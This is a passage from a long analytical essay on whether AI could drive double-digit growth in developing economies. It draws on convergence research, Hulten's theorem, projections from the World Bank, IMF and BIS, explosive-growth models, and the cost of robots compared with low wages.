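The 8,100 figure is not a reliable estimate. The formula uses continuously compounded rates, and a 20 percent annual rise is only 18.2 percent on that basis, which lowers the figure to about 3,300. More seriously, the formula is an approximation that works well only for small gaps. In the exact version of the model that Mankiw and colleagues used, a country that had US technology and institutions and lacked only equipment and skills would start growing at 22 percent if the gap were 37-fold, compared with 9 percent in the approximation. A 30-fold gap would be enough for 20 percent growth.

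But this would require the country's equipment and skills to both grow by about a third in the first year. Factories can sometimes expand that fast, but children can't finish school sooner just because the rewards for education have gone up. So the slower figures are probably more realistic as long as a country has to train its own skilled workers.

This suggests one way AI could raise the speed of catch-up as well as the steady state. If AI systems could do the work of the engineers, accountants and doctors a country lacks, the country would not have to wait to educate a generation, and λ might move from 2 percent towards the 4 or 6 percent in the model without skills. At 6 percent, the same 37-fold jump would start growth at almost 24 percent a year. But AI that replaced ordinary workers would raise the capital share, which lowers λ even as it raises the steady state.

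### When poor countries began to catch up

Even with conditional convergence, a country whose steady state is low can stay poor. Living standards depend on unconditional convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster on average with nothing held equal, and for decades this did not happen. Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated its rate at −0.37 percent a year, with a standard error of 0.18, for 98 countries from 1960 to 1985, so the richer countries had grown slightly faster.

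In the 1990s, poorer economies began to grow faster than richer ones on average. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) tests for this convergence from every starting year between 1960 and 2010, using three international datasets. It finds either divergence or no clear pattern for starting years up to 1995, and convergence in all three datasets for later ones. For example, US income per person was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990, but 9 times in 2017.

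Poorer economies caught up slowly, though. Patel and colleagues estimate the speed at 0.43 percent a year (standard error 0.16) for 124 countries between 2000 and 2019. At that pace, a typical developing country would need about 170 years to close half its gap.

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found a similar shift in growth measured over ten-year periods. Incomes diverged at 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. This was partly because growth in the richest quarter of countries slowed after 2000. Growth in each of the other three quarters had sped up during the 1990s and early 2000s.

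At a convergence speed of 0.7 percent a year, a country with one seventeenth of US income per person, about sub-Saharan Africa's level at purchasing power parity, would be expected to grow 2 percentage points faster than the United States. If US income per person grows by 2 percent a year, the poorer country's would grow by 4 percent. This was the average pattern in the best period for convergence on record, and sub-Saharan Africa grew more slowly than this pattern implies. Patel and colleagues found that excluding the region raised the estimated speed by about 0.75 percentage points.

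Middle-income countries grew faster than both rich and low-income ones, which doesn't fit the simple formula, in which the largest gap gives the fastest growth. Parello and Venturini suggest in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* that firms must pay a large one-off cost to adapt foreign technology, and that this cost rises with distance from the frontier. Using data for 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, they found that countries benefited from the frontier's knowledge only if their capital per worker was at least about a quarter of the US level. Most poorer economies are far below that. If the threshold is real, AI would help them most by making other technologies cheaper to adapt, and least if it needed a lot of equipment.

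### Convergence in factories

Manufacturing is the main exception to slow convergence. In *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013), Dani Rodrik compared growth in output per worker in the same industries across 118 countries. Industries further behind the frontier grew faster, even without controlling for other differences between countries, and his main estimate of the convergence rate was 2.9 percent a year. At that rate, output per worker in an industry with a tenth of the frontier's productivity would grow almost 7 percentage points a year faster than at the frontier, even in a country with poor institutions.

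Whole economies did not catch up as factories did, because factories employed too few people in poor countries and their share of employment rose too slowly. The data mainly cover registered firms and leave out the small workshops where many people in poor countries make things. Still, Rodrik's result shows that a country doesn't need to fix everything before part of its economy can catch up quickly. It also helps explain why the East Asian economies, which moved millions of people into factories, grew so much faster than a 2 percent convergence rate would suggest.

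### What the regressions measure

Acemoglu and Molina (2022) dispute that convergence began in the 1990s. In *Comment*, a published reply to Kremer and colleagues, they argue that the apparent change is a statistical artefact. They prefer a method that gives each country its own constant, or fixed effect, to capture lasting features such as geography and institutions. With this method, they found that 88 percent of countries tended to return to their own income path, and that the strength of this tendency had barely changed since the 1960s. They attribute the apparent change to a shift in the bias caused by leaving out the fixed effects.

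Kremer and colleagues replied that fixed effects remove exactly the differences between countries that a study of convergence examines. When they let each country's constant vary from decade to decade, the constants moved closer together after 1990.

A more recent study shows how much the answer depends on the question. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, applied several methods to 157 countries from 1950 to 2019:

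| What countries converge to | Speed per year |
|---|---|
| A common income level, or one adjusted for a few country characteristics | 0.3–0.6% |
| Separate levels that all grow at the same rate | about 3% |
| Each country's own path, with its own growth rate | about 11% |

Pesaran and Smith regard the first two estimates as badly biased and side with the critics of Kremer and colleagues. But their own estimate of 11 percent can't serve as λ in the AI example. It implies an average delay of about six years, which they compare to the length of a business cycle, so it describes how quickly Kenya returns to its own path after a bad year, not how quickly it approaches US income. The simple comparison that Kremer and colleagues made is the relevant one for judging whether poor countries are catching up with rich ones, and it shows a real but modest change after 1990. Acemoglu and Molina have a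 stronger case when they object to drawing causal conclusions from it.

Researchers estimated these speeds from countries whose steady states mostly changed slowly, so the estimates may not hold where steady states change quickly. The regressions also cannot show that a country would grow faster if it copied the features of fast growers. Investment and schooling may rise because an economy is already growing, and both may depend on something nobody measured.

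Kremer and colleagues, who call their work descriptive, found that countries scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of political rights in 1985 grew on average 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. By 2005, the same advantage predicted almost no extra growth. Across all the policies and institutions they examined, the strength of the link with growth in 1985 barely predicted its strength in 2005. Only the links with investment, population growth and schooling persisted. Perhaps policies had become similar enough to matter less, or perhaps the early results were partly chance. Either way, it would be a mistake to forecast growth by estimating how much AI might improve a government's policies and multiplying by a coefficient from an old growth regression.

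### The stall of the 2020s

Many poorer countries may already have stopped catching up, having not gained on the richest since 2019. *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Bank's forecast that by the end of 2026, a quarter of developing economies, a third of low-income ones and half of those affected by conflict or fragility will have lower incomes than before the pandemic. In June, the Bank forecast growth of 1.6 percent per person in sub-Saharan Africa for 2026, a pace at which incomes take 44 years to double. South Asia, led by India, was still the fastest-growing developing region.

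The Bank blames a series of shocks: the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, high inflation, rising interest rates and now the war in the Middle East. In the Solow model, a shock that leaves a country below its own path should do only temporary harm, and Pesaran and Smith's estimates suggest that most countries recover within several years. Weak investment is more worrying because it lowers the path itself. Lichtenberg reports that private investment in developing economies has grown less than half as fast in the 2020s as in the previous decade. If that continues, part of any boost from AI will only offset the growth lost to weak investment.

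## From time saved on tasks to national output

AI helps people finish tasks such as writing a report or reading a scan sooner. These savings would have to raise national output a great deal to turn the stalled growth of the 2020s into double-digit growth. Most estimates of their total effect rely on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem

Hulten showed that when one part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, GDP rises by the size of the improvement multiplied by that part's sales as a share of GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending. If the technology becomes 10 percent less productive, total output falls by 2 percent, and an equal improvement would raise output by about 2 percent.

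The theorem works because, in a competitive market, resources cost about what they could produce elsewhere. If a bank processes the same loans with $1 million less of its clerks' time, those clerks can produce roughly $1 million worth of something else, provided they find other work.

For AI, economists apply the theorem to tasks:

productivity gain = share of value added in tasks AI could improve × adoption × average cost saving

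Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and across a country it sums to GDP. Suppose AI could improve tasks worth 20 percent of value added, firms use it for half of those tasks, and it cuts the cost of that half by 30 percent. AI then affects 10 percent of value added and raises productivity by 3 percent in total. Spread over ten years, this adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which then returns to its old rate unless AI keeps improving.

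The best-known estimate is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He assumed that US firms would find AI profitable for just under 5 percent of tasks within a decade, and that it would save 27 percent of labour costs in those tasks, or about 14 percent of their total cost. According to the World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. That is about 0.07 points a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that GDP would rise by 0.93 to 1.56 percent in total, depending on how much firms invest. Acemoglu suspects that even these estimates are too high, because AI is likely to take on the easiest-to-learn tasks first and returns should diminish as it moves on to harder ones. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*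 (2026) also draws this point from his work.

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs were far more optimistic in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They expected widespread adoption to raise global GDP by 7 percent over ten years and, according to a survey of estimates in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), to add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth. With a capital share of one third, that corresponds to about 1 point of TFP growth, roughly 15 times Acemoglu's estimate. US studies estimate that AI makes 5 to 15 percent of tasks more productive, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). That range can explain only a threefold difference, so the Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu estimates must also be based on very different assumptions about savings.

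### Which jobs AI could affect

Researchers usually estimate the first term of the formula from exposure, the share of jobs that AI could in principle affect. According to the IMF, 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, compared with 40 percent in emerging and developing economies and 26 percent in low-income countries.

The World Development Report gives much lower figures. AI could augment 16.2 percent of jobs and automate 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries, a group that includes China and Brazil as well as the poorer economies. In high-income countries, AI could automate 14.2 percent.

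The two institutions differ mainly in the threshold they use to count an occupation as exposed. Both score occupations by how well AI could do or assist with their tasks. The IMF counts an occupation as exposed if it scores above the median occupation, while the World Bank uses a higher threshold that only about a quarter of occupations pass. When the Bank lowers its threshold to the median, its shares come close to the IMF's.

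The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes in the report's foreword that less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies are "susceptible to AI automation", compared with more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure loosely matches 4.5 percent, but the second is far above 14.2 percent. Elsewhere the report estimates that about a third of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI through either augmentation or automation. The foreword probably compares automation alone in developing economies with total exposure in rich ones, which exaggerates the difference. On a consistent definition, the share of automatable jobs is about three times as large in rich countries.

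Hulten's formula uses shares of value added, so none of these employment shares can go straight into it. A bank clerk and a subsistence farmer each count as one job, but the clerk usually earns more, so exposed jobs account for a larger share of a poor country's output than of its employment. But an exposed job also includes many tasks that AI can't do.

### A ceiling on the savings

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes in productivity. The effect of large changes depends on whether cheap tasks can replace expensive ones, and often they can't. For example, a farm with unlimited free accounting still needs people to harvest the crop.

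Suppose an economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, AI does 26 percent of all work at no cost, and the workers it frees move into the remaining 74 percent. Each remaining task then has 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as many workers as before, so output rises by 35 percent. This is a one-time gain, which adds about 3 percentage points to annual growth if it is spread over a decade.

| Share of all work AI does free | Total rise in output | Growth per year over ten years |
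|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 21% | 27% | 2.4% |
| 26% | 35% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 67% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 150% | 9.6% |

The 26 percent row assumes that AI could do all the work in every exposed job in a low-income country at no cost, which is very generous. If those jobs earned 40 percent of all wages, the 40 percent row would be a better guide. The calculation also assumes that equipment and buildings grow as fast as output. With no new capital and a capital share of 0.4, the 35 percent gain shrinks to about 20 percent.

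Total GDP in low-income countries is already forecast to grow 5.6 percent a year, so AI would have to supply only the growth beyond that. To raise growth to 10 percent a year for a decade, AI would have to do about a third of all work for free. To raise it to Amodei's 20 percent, AI would have to do 72 percent of all work for free.

These ceilings apply only if the fixed proportions hold. Output could rise further if people switched their spending towards whatever AI made cheap, and there is no ceiling if machines can do every task.

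### Projections for developing economies

Several institutions have turned such calculations into growth projections. The World Bank published one set of scenarios in June 2026 and another estimate in its World Development Report. At the IMF, Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues modelled the effects on different country groups in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published two studies by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues: a working paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), and a shorter bulletin, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026).

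| Projection | Method | Coverage | Result for developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Hulten's theorem | United States | No estimate |
| Briggs and Kodnani | Task exposure and assumed savings | Global | Smaller gains than in advanced economies |
| World Bank, June 2026 | Assumed rises in TFP growth | 83 economies | 0.6, 1 or about 1.9 points a year, as in rich countries |
| World Bank, World Development Report | Published estimates, adjusted for exposure and adoption | 52 countries | Potential growth rises from 4.1% to 4.9% at best |
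| Cerutti and colleagues | Global model with several industries | Global | Low-income countries gain less than half as much as advanced ones |
| Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025 | Industry growth from 2022 to 2023 | 56 economies | 0.4 points more growth than in Cambodia |
| Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026 | Simulation in which AI adds 0.5% a year to US TFP | 70 countries | GDP gain over 2 points smaller than in advanced economies |

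The World Bank's June scenarios are the most optimistic for developing economies, but they are assumptions rather than forecasts. The first adds 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, the median estimate for the United States over ten years (Albert, Selcuk and colleagues 2026, *Global Monthly*). Information technology added about as much there, 0.5 points. The second adds 1 point. In the third, which the Bank calls transformative, global TFP grows 2.7 percent a year, compared with a baseline of 0.8 percent. The Bank chose 2.7 percent by assuming a repeat of the strongest ten years of productivity growth on record across economies.

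The World Bank applies the same productivity gains to rich and developing countries and calls the results upper bounds. It puts developing economies' potential growth, the fastest pace they can sustain without pushing up inflation, at 4.1 percent a year in the 2020s. Adding the transformative scenario's 1.9 points gives 6 percent. The scenarios leave out any extra investment that higher productivity would attract. If capital kept pace with output and labour's share of income were 0.6, the 1.9 points would become about 3.2, and growth would reach 7.3 percent.

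The World Development Report's best case of 4.9 percent is lower because it accounts for how little developing countries use AI. In that case, advanced economies' potential growth rises by 2.4 points, from 1.2 to 3.6 percent, which is three times the gain in developing countries. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to adoption and one-third to exposure. If developing countries adopted AI as widely as rich ones, their best case would therefore be roughly 6 percent, about the same as the transformative scenario.

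The BIS working paper is the only one of these studies to look for AI's effects in actual growth figures. Gambacorta and colleagues found that industries well suited to AI, such as finance, grew faster than others in countries that scored highly on the IMF's index of AI preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. One standard deviation more preparedness was associated with a growth advantage of about 2 points for industries highly exposed to AI over barely exposed ones. The researchers used this result to calculate how much such a rise in preparedness would add to each country's growth.

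The estimates are relative to Cambodia, where the estimated effect was smallest. Advanced economies gained 0.6 points more than Cambodia on average, and developing ones 0.4, or 0.45 in the later bulletin. The developing group includes Singapore and Hong Kong. These figures can show only how AI's effect on growth might differ between countries, not how much it added in any of them. The data cover little more than the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and chatbots seem unlikely to have changed whole industries by then. The differences could have other causes, such as rising interest rates helping banks more in some countries than in others.

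In the bulletin's long-run simulation, halving every country's shortfall in preparedness relative to the United States would reduce advanced economies' extra gain in GDP from more than 2 points to less than 1.

Firms are more optimistic. In a World Bank survey of businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, firms expected AI to raise their output by 11 percent over three years with the same number of workers, or 3.5 percent a year. If the technology developed rapidly, they expected 21 percent, or 6.6 percent a year. But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five employees and left out farming, while more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

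### What more capable AI would change

These projections may already be out of date. Their evidence on cost savings comes mostly from trials in which people used the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 for tasks that took minutes or hours. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of AI companies' research.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how much more time people save with better models. He gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks lasting about 26 minutes on average, and randomly assigned them one of 13 language models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by another 8 percent. Assuming that models keep improving, he used Acemoglu's framework to project that AI would raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade,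 or 1.8 percent a year.

Faster work alone can't produce a 20 percent gain. AI would also have to affect a far larger share of tasks than Acemoglu assumed. If it affected only 5 percent of the economy, doing all of that work at no cost would save about 5 percent of total costs.

Merali may have underestimated what agents can do, since his participants used ordinary chatbots with limited access to other software and gained much less on tasks that needed it. But he also found that newer models produced better work on their own, while people using them did no better than people using older ones, so some of the benefit may depend on letting AI work alone. If his 20 percent estimate is right for the United States and low-income countries gain less than half as much, as Cerutti and colleagues found, AI would add less than 1 percent a year to their growth.

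Better AI can raise each term of the formula, but not equally. The cost saving can't exceed 100 percent, so raising it could lift the total gain in the earlier example from 3 percent to about 10 percent at most. The share of tasks AI affects has more room to grow, especially in poor countries, where most people do manual work. In one World Bank scenario, AI progresses moderately and a quarter of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed to it by 2035. In another, AI spreads to routine manual work in factories and on farms, and more than half of employment is exposed.

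If AI did half of all work for free, output would double over the decade, growing 7.2 percent a year. Added to potential growth of 4.1 percent, that would bring total GDP growth into double digits. But manual work requires robots, which cost money, so more capable office software alone wouldn't get a farming country to that rate.

### Growth from AI-made inventions

The task formula covers only work that people already do, so it leaves out new products and methods, which could eventually matter more. A poor country could benefit from a drug or crop variety that AI helped invent abroad, even if hardly any of its own people used AI.

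*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* includes such research in its growth model. In simplified form:

TFP growth = θ × AI research × A^(−β)

A is current productivity, θ sets how effective the research is, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* sets β at 3.1, so doubling productivity divides the growth contributed by each unit of research by 8.6 (2^3.1 ≈ 8.6). A permanent hundredfold increase in research would eventually make the economy about 4.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been.

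Suppose such inventions also raised a poor country's steady-state income per person 4.4-fold. At the usual convergence speed of 2 percent a year, its income per person would at first grow about 3 points a year faster. At 6 percent, it would grow almost 9 points faster. This requires that the country can use all the new technology and that the research is finished before the catching up begins.

Economists disagree about how fast research could go with AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI automates the making of both goods and ideas, but the tasks that still need people hold growth back. Laboratory experiments and field trials could also hold it back. The paper describes another 2026 model in which growth can be explosive despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

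High-yielding crop varieties are probably the best precedent for AI in poor countries. Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021) that these varieties raised crop yields in developing countries by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay in their arrival would have left GDP per person 17 percent lower in 2010. The varieties were one of the most valuable inventions ever for the world's poor, but they raised yields by an average of only 0.8 percent a year.

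AI might produce the next such varieties sooner. Farming makes up about a quarter of GDP in low-income countries. If new seeds let farmers produce 50 percent more with the same land, labour and fertiliser, and every farmer adopted them within ten years, GDP would rise by about 12 percent under Hulten's theorem, or 1.2 points a year. The gain would be smaller if larger harvests pushed down crop prices and farmers could not find other work.

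Cheaper energy could add a similar amount. In a country that spends a tenth of its GDP on energy, halving the cost would raise output by about 5 percent. The effect could be much larger where power cuts leave factories idle, because the missing electricity is worth far more than its price.

Medicine, Amodei's main example, is likely to save many lives but add to growth more slowly. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson found in *Disease and Development* (2007) that the medical advances of the 1940s and 1950s greatly raised life expectancy and population but did not clearly raise GDP per person. But Hoyt Bleakley's *Malaria Eradication in the Americas* (2010) found that people born after the eradication campaigns earned more as adults than earlier generations had. Even so, most children born in 2030 with protection from a new malaria vaccine won't start work until the late 2040s.

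## If machines could do all the work

In the calculations so far, work that only people can do limits growth. The strongest theoretical case for 20 percent growth removes this limit by assuming that AI and robots could do every job, including building more robots. A country could then expand its workforce just by investing.

### Growth without diminishing returns

In the Solow model, the tailor's tenth sewing machine adds little because nobody is free to run it. A machine that runs itself adds as much as the first one did. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines:

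output = q × capital

Here q is the output that one dollar of capital produces in a year. The country invests part of this output in new machines, while some old ones wear out. Capital therefore grows at the rate below, and because q stays constant, so does output:

growth = saving rate × q − depreciation

Suppose a country saves and invests 25 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. If a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5 percent. For 20 percent growth, a dollar of capital would have to produce a dollar a year, so the country's yearly output would equal the value of its capital stock.

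| Saving rate | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 11% | 15% | 19% | 35% |

These are growth rates for total GDP. Most economies have capital worth two to four years' output, which puts q between 0.25 and 0.5. So 20 percent growth would take either much more productive machines or very high saving.

The best-known estimate depends on a high saving rate. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), growth settles at about 18 percent a year once machines can do everything. Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) explains that in this scenario q, the annual output per unit of capital, is 0.5, depreciation is 10 percent, and people invest 56 percent of output because returns are so high. With the same q and depreciation but a 25 percent saving rate,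 growth would be only 2.5 percent. China's saving rate peaked at about half of its income, and few poor countries have come close to that.

Removing diminishing returns also removes the main reason for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. The speed of convergence falls as the capital share rises, and reaches zero when all income goes to capital. A poor country with the same saving rate and q as a rich one would then grow just as fast and never catch up, and one that saved less would fall further behind every year.

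### Cheaper machines and foreign investment

A country that can't save 56 percent of its output could still grow quickly if machines became cheaper. Suppose q starts at 0.4 and the price of machines falls by 10 percent a year relative to the price of what they produce. Each dollar saved then buys more machines than the year before. With 25 percent saving, growth rises from 5 percent in the first year to 21 percent in the tenth, and averages almost 12 percent. The country can import the cheaper machines, so it doesn't have to invent anything. But if its competitors buy the machines too, the price of its products may also fall, and it would gain less.

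Foreign investment adds to the saving rate in the formula. With q at 0.4, reaching 20 percent growth this way would take foreign investment worth 37.5 percent of GDP every year. Foreign companies have usually invested only a few percent of GDP a year in developing countries. Part of the extra output would also go to foreign investors as returns, not to residents.

### Models of explosive growth

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought much of this theory together in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. He argues that for most of history, higher output allowed the population to grow, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent.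 This feedback loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could do research and produce goods might restore it, since higher output could pay for more AI.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out, or a few tasks that machines can't do may limit overall growth. Economists in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. On average, they forecast that world income per person would grow about 2.1 percent a year until 2100. All of them put at least a 90 percent chance on growth below 5 percent, although the survey didn't ask them to consider advanced AI.

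Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research. They also consider whether land and other natural resources would prevent this. If the supply of land is fixed, long-run growth in their model equals productivity growth divided by land's share of income. If land earns 5 percent of income, productivity growth of 1 percent a year produces output growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an ordinary economy where capital earns one third of income.

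Their 5 percent is an upper estimate of the share of income that now comes from natural resources. Many poorer economies depend more on farming and mining. If land and minerals accounted for 15 percent of a country's income, the same formula would give growth of 6.7 percent.

The research group Epoch AI built a more detailed simulation called *GATE* (2025). In it, investment in chips and algorithms lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the RAND research institute ran 1,000 simulations of two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, and growth averages 2.0 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. In "Agent World", AI systems can fully replace workers and researchers and can copy themselves. Each is as productive as one to ten people, but their number depends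 on how much computing hardware the economy has built.

| Model | Growth with advanced AI | What it covers | Poorer economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Over 30% a year is plausible by 2100 | World output | Not separate |
| Trammell and Korinek | Depends on how easily machines replace people | Mainly industrialised economies | Not separate |
| Epoch AI | 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year | World output, with one typical household | Not separate |
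| Sytsma | 5.8% a year on average from 2025 to 2045, with a median of 4.6% | One advanced economy, based on the United States | None |
| Latham-Proença | 18% a year after a 15-year transition | Rich and developing economies | The same boost, ten years later |

Epoch AI's results differ from Sytsma's partly because of how much investment goes into AI. In GATE's default simulation, the world immediately puts about a fifth of its output into AI. Sytsma assumes that between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP goes to computing hardware. His highest growth rates come from simulations in which AI systems make up more than 90 percent of researchers, while partial automation of research adds little to growth.

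GATE also produces fast growth long before machines can do everything. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Even after they add cautious investors, too little research spending and workers who can't change jobs, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. For the same 40 percent share, the fixed-proportions calculation in the previous section gave only 5.2 percent a year over a decade.

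One reason for the difference is that GATE lets cheap tasks partly replace expensive ones. Its substitution setting, ρ, is −0.65. If AI does a share f of all work at no cost and the workers it frees move to other tasks, the amount of work done rises by a factor of:

(1 − f)^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

For f = 40 percent, this factor is 3.7, compared with 1.7 under fixed proportions. For f = 26 percent, the share of jobs exposed to AI in low-income countries, it is 2.1 instead of 1.35. If equipment kept pace, a factor of 2.1 would add 7.9 points a year to growth over a decade, compared with 3.1 points for a factor of 1.35. So the ceiling for low-income countries depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace each other, and Epoch AI acknowledges there is little evidence on this.

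GATE's default results should not be read as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho call its prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". The model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, far more than actual spending. It also assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task, although Epoch AI notes that much of this work would need robots.

Only Latham-Proença's model produces growth near Amodei's figure in developing countries. Rich countries' growth per person rises from 2 to 18 percent a year, and developing countries outside China get the same 16-point boost ten years later, on top of their usual 2.5 percent. If machines eventually take over only half of the work people do now, growth in developing countries reaches about 8 percent. But the model assumes that developing countries eventually get the same boost, so it can't test whether they would. It also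 leaves out trade, capital flows and who owns the machines.

Under the central figures, a ten-year delay in getting the boost would by itself leave a country with about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had. The Industrial Revolution is a worrying precedent. Income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

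### How robots could widen the gap

IMF economists have modelled how the same technology could leave poor countries behind. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*, Alonso, Kothari and Rehman (2020) explain a model they built with Andrew Berg and Chris Papageorgiou. In it, one rich and one developing country produce goods with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", which include AI and other new technology. When robots become more productive, the gap between the countries widens in three ways.

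The first is through wages. Wages are higher in the rich country because its productivity is higher, so its firms use more robots and gain more when robots improve. This effect depends on robots being good substitutes for workers. On its own, it would make the developing country fall behind the rich one but would not make it poorer.

The second is through investment. Better robots raise the return on capital most where firms use them most, so money leaves the developing country to pay for robots and buildings in the rich one. The developing country's GDP falls for a time. This happens only if capital can move freely between countries and the world's savings are limited. In the machine-growth formula, a country with a q of 0.4 that lost investment worth 5 percent of its GDP would grow by 3 percent a year instead of 5.

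The third is through trade. The developing country specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. If robots replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more productive, those goods become cheaper on world markets. The country can then buy less with its exports, perhaps permanently, and its GDP could even fall.

This last assumption looks less secure than it did in 2020, because language models have so far been better at office work than at manual work. If AI makes expert services cheap while factory and farm work still needs people, countries that import expertise and export manual goods could gain. Countries that export office services, such as India and the Philippines, would be at greater risk.

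The wage and investment effects don't depend on that assumption, and they seem harder to dismiss. Alonso and colleagues also note that firms use more robots where wages are higher, though this doesn't show that robots will make countries diverge. The newer IMF model by Cerutti and colleagues suggests that low-income countries would probably still gain less from AI even with better preparation and access to technology.

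Both the explosive-growth models and the IMF model assume that machines can easily replace workers. Whether poor countries would boom or fall behind depends less on that assumption than on where investors put the machines and whether the machines are worth using where labour is cheap.

### What robots can do so far

Robots still lag well behind AI software, but they are getting cheaper. In 2025, the Chinese company Unitree advertised a small humanoid robot for $5,900, and the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household model. However, 1X planned to have its staff control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned.

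Factories offer better evidence of reliability. The US company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during an 11-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They ran for about 1,250 hours, roughly seven months of full-time work for one person. That is real progress, but the robots did one repetitive task in a tidy building. Latham-Proença wrote in August 2026 that there was still no credible estimate of how much an economy run by robots would produce per dollar of capital.

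Farming, which employs more than half of workers in low-income countries, is much less predictable than factory work. The clearest success in automating it is the crop-spraying drone. The manufacturer DJI estimated that about 400,000 were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, and India's government subsidises drones for women's groups that spray fields for a fee. A drone can spray in minutes what takes hours with a backpack sprayer, so it can pay for itself even where wages are low. Weeding around young plants or picking soft fruit is harder to automate. Although tractors were invented more than a century ago, many African farmers still prepare their land with hand tools.

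On building sites, robots can mark out floors, tie steel bars and lay some kinds of brick, but people still do most of the work. Care has also proved difficult to automate, even in Japan, where the government has spent heavily on robots for older people. A 2019 survey found that only about one in ten Japanese care institutions had introduced a care robot. The anthropologist James Wright found in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) that robots could create extra work for staff, who had to move, set up and supervise them. In poorer economies, relatives do most care without pay, which GDP doesn't count. Robots that replaced them would raise GDP mainly by letting them take paid work.

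### Why low wages delay replacement

Even a robot that could do all of this would not be worth buying everywhere. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts five years, runs for 4,000 hours a year and works half as fast as a person. Repaying a five-year loan for it at 20 percent interest costs about $6,700 a year. Repairs add $2,000 and electricity $300, for a total of $9,000 a year. In that year the robot does as much as a person would in 2,000 hours, so each hour of human work it replaces costs $4.50.

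Farm workers in the United States earn about $19 an hour, so the robot would save their employers a great deal. A casual farm labourer in India earns roughly $4 a day, or 50 cents an hour, and the robot would cost nine times as much as the labourer. The table shows what the robot would have to cost to match different wages.

| Local wage per hour | Break-even price, half human speed | Break-even price, full human speed |
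|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1,600 | $3,900 |
| $1 | $3,900 | $8,500 |
| $2 | $8,500 | $17,700 |
| $5 | $22,300 | $45,300 |
| $19 | $86,800 | $174,300 |

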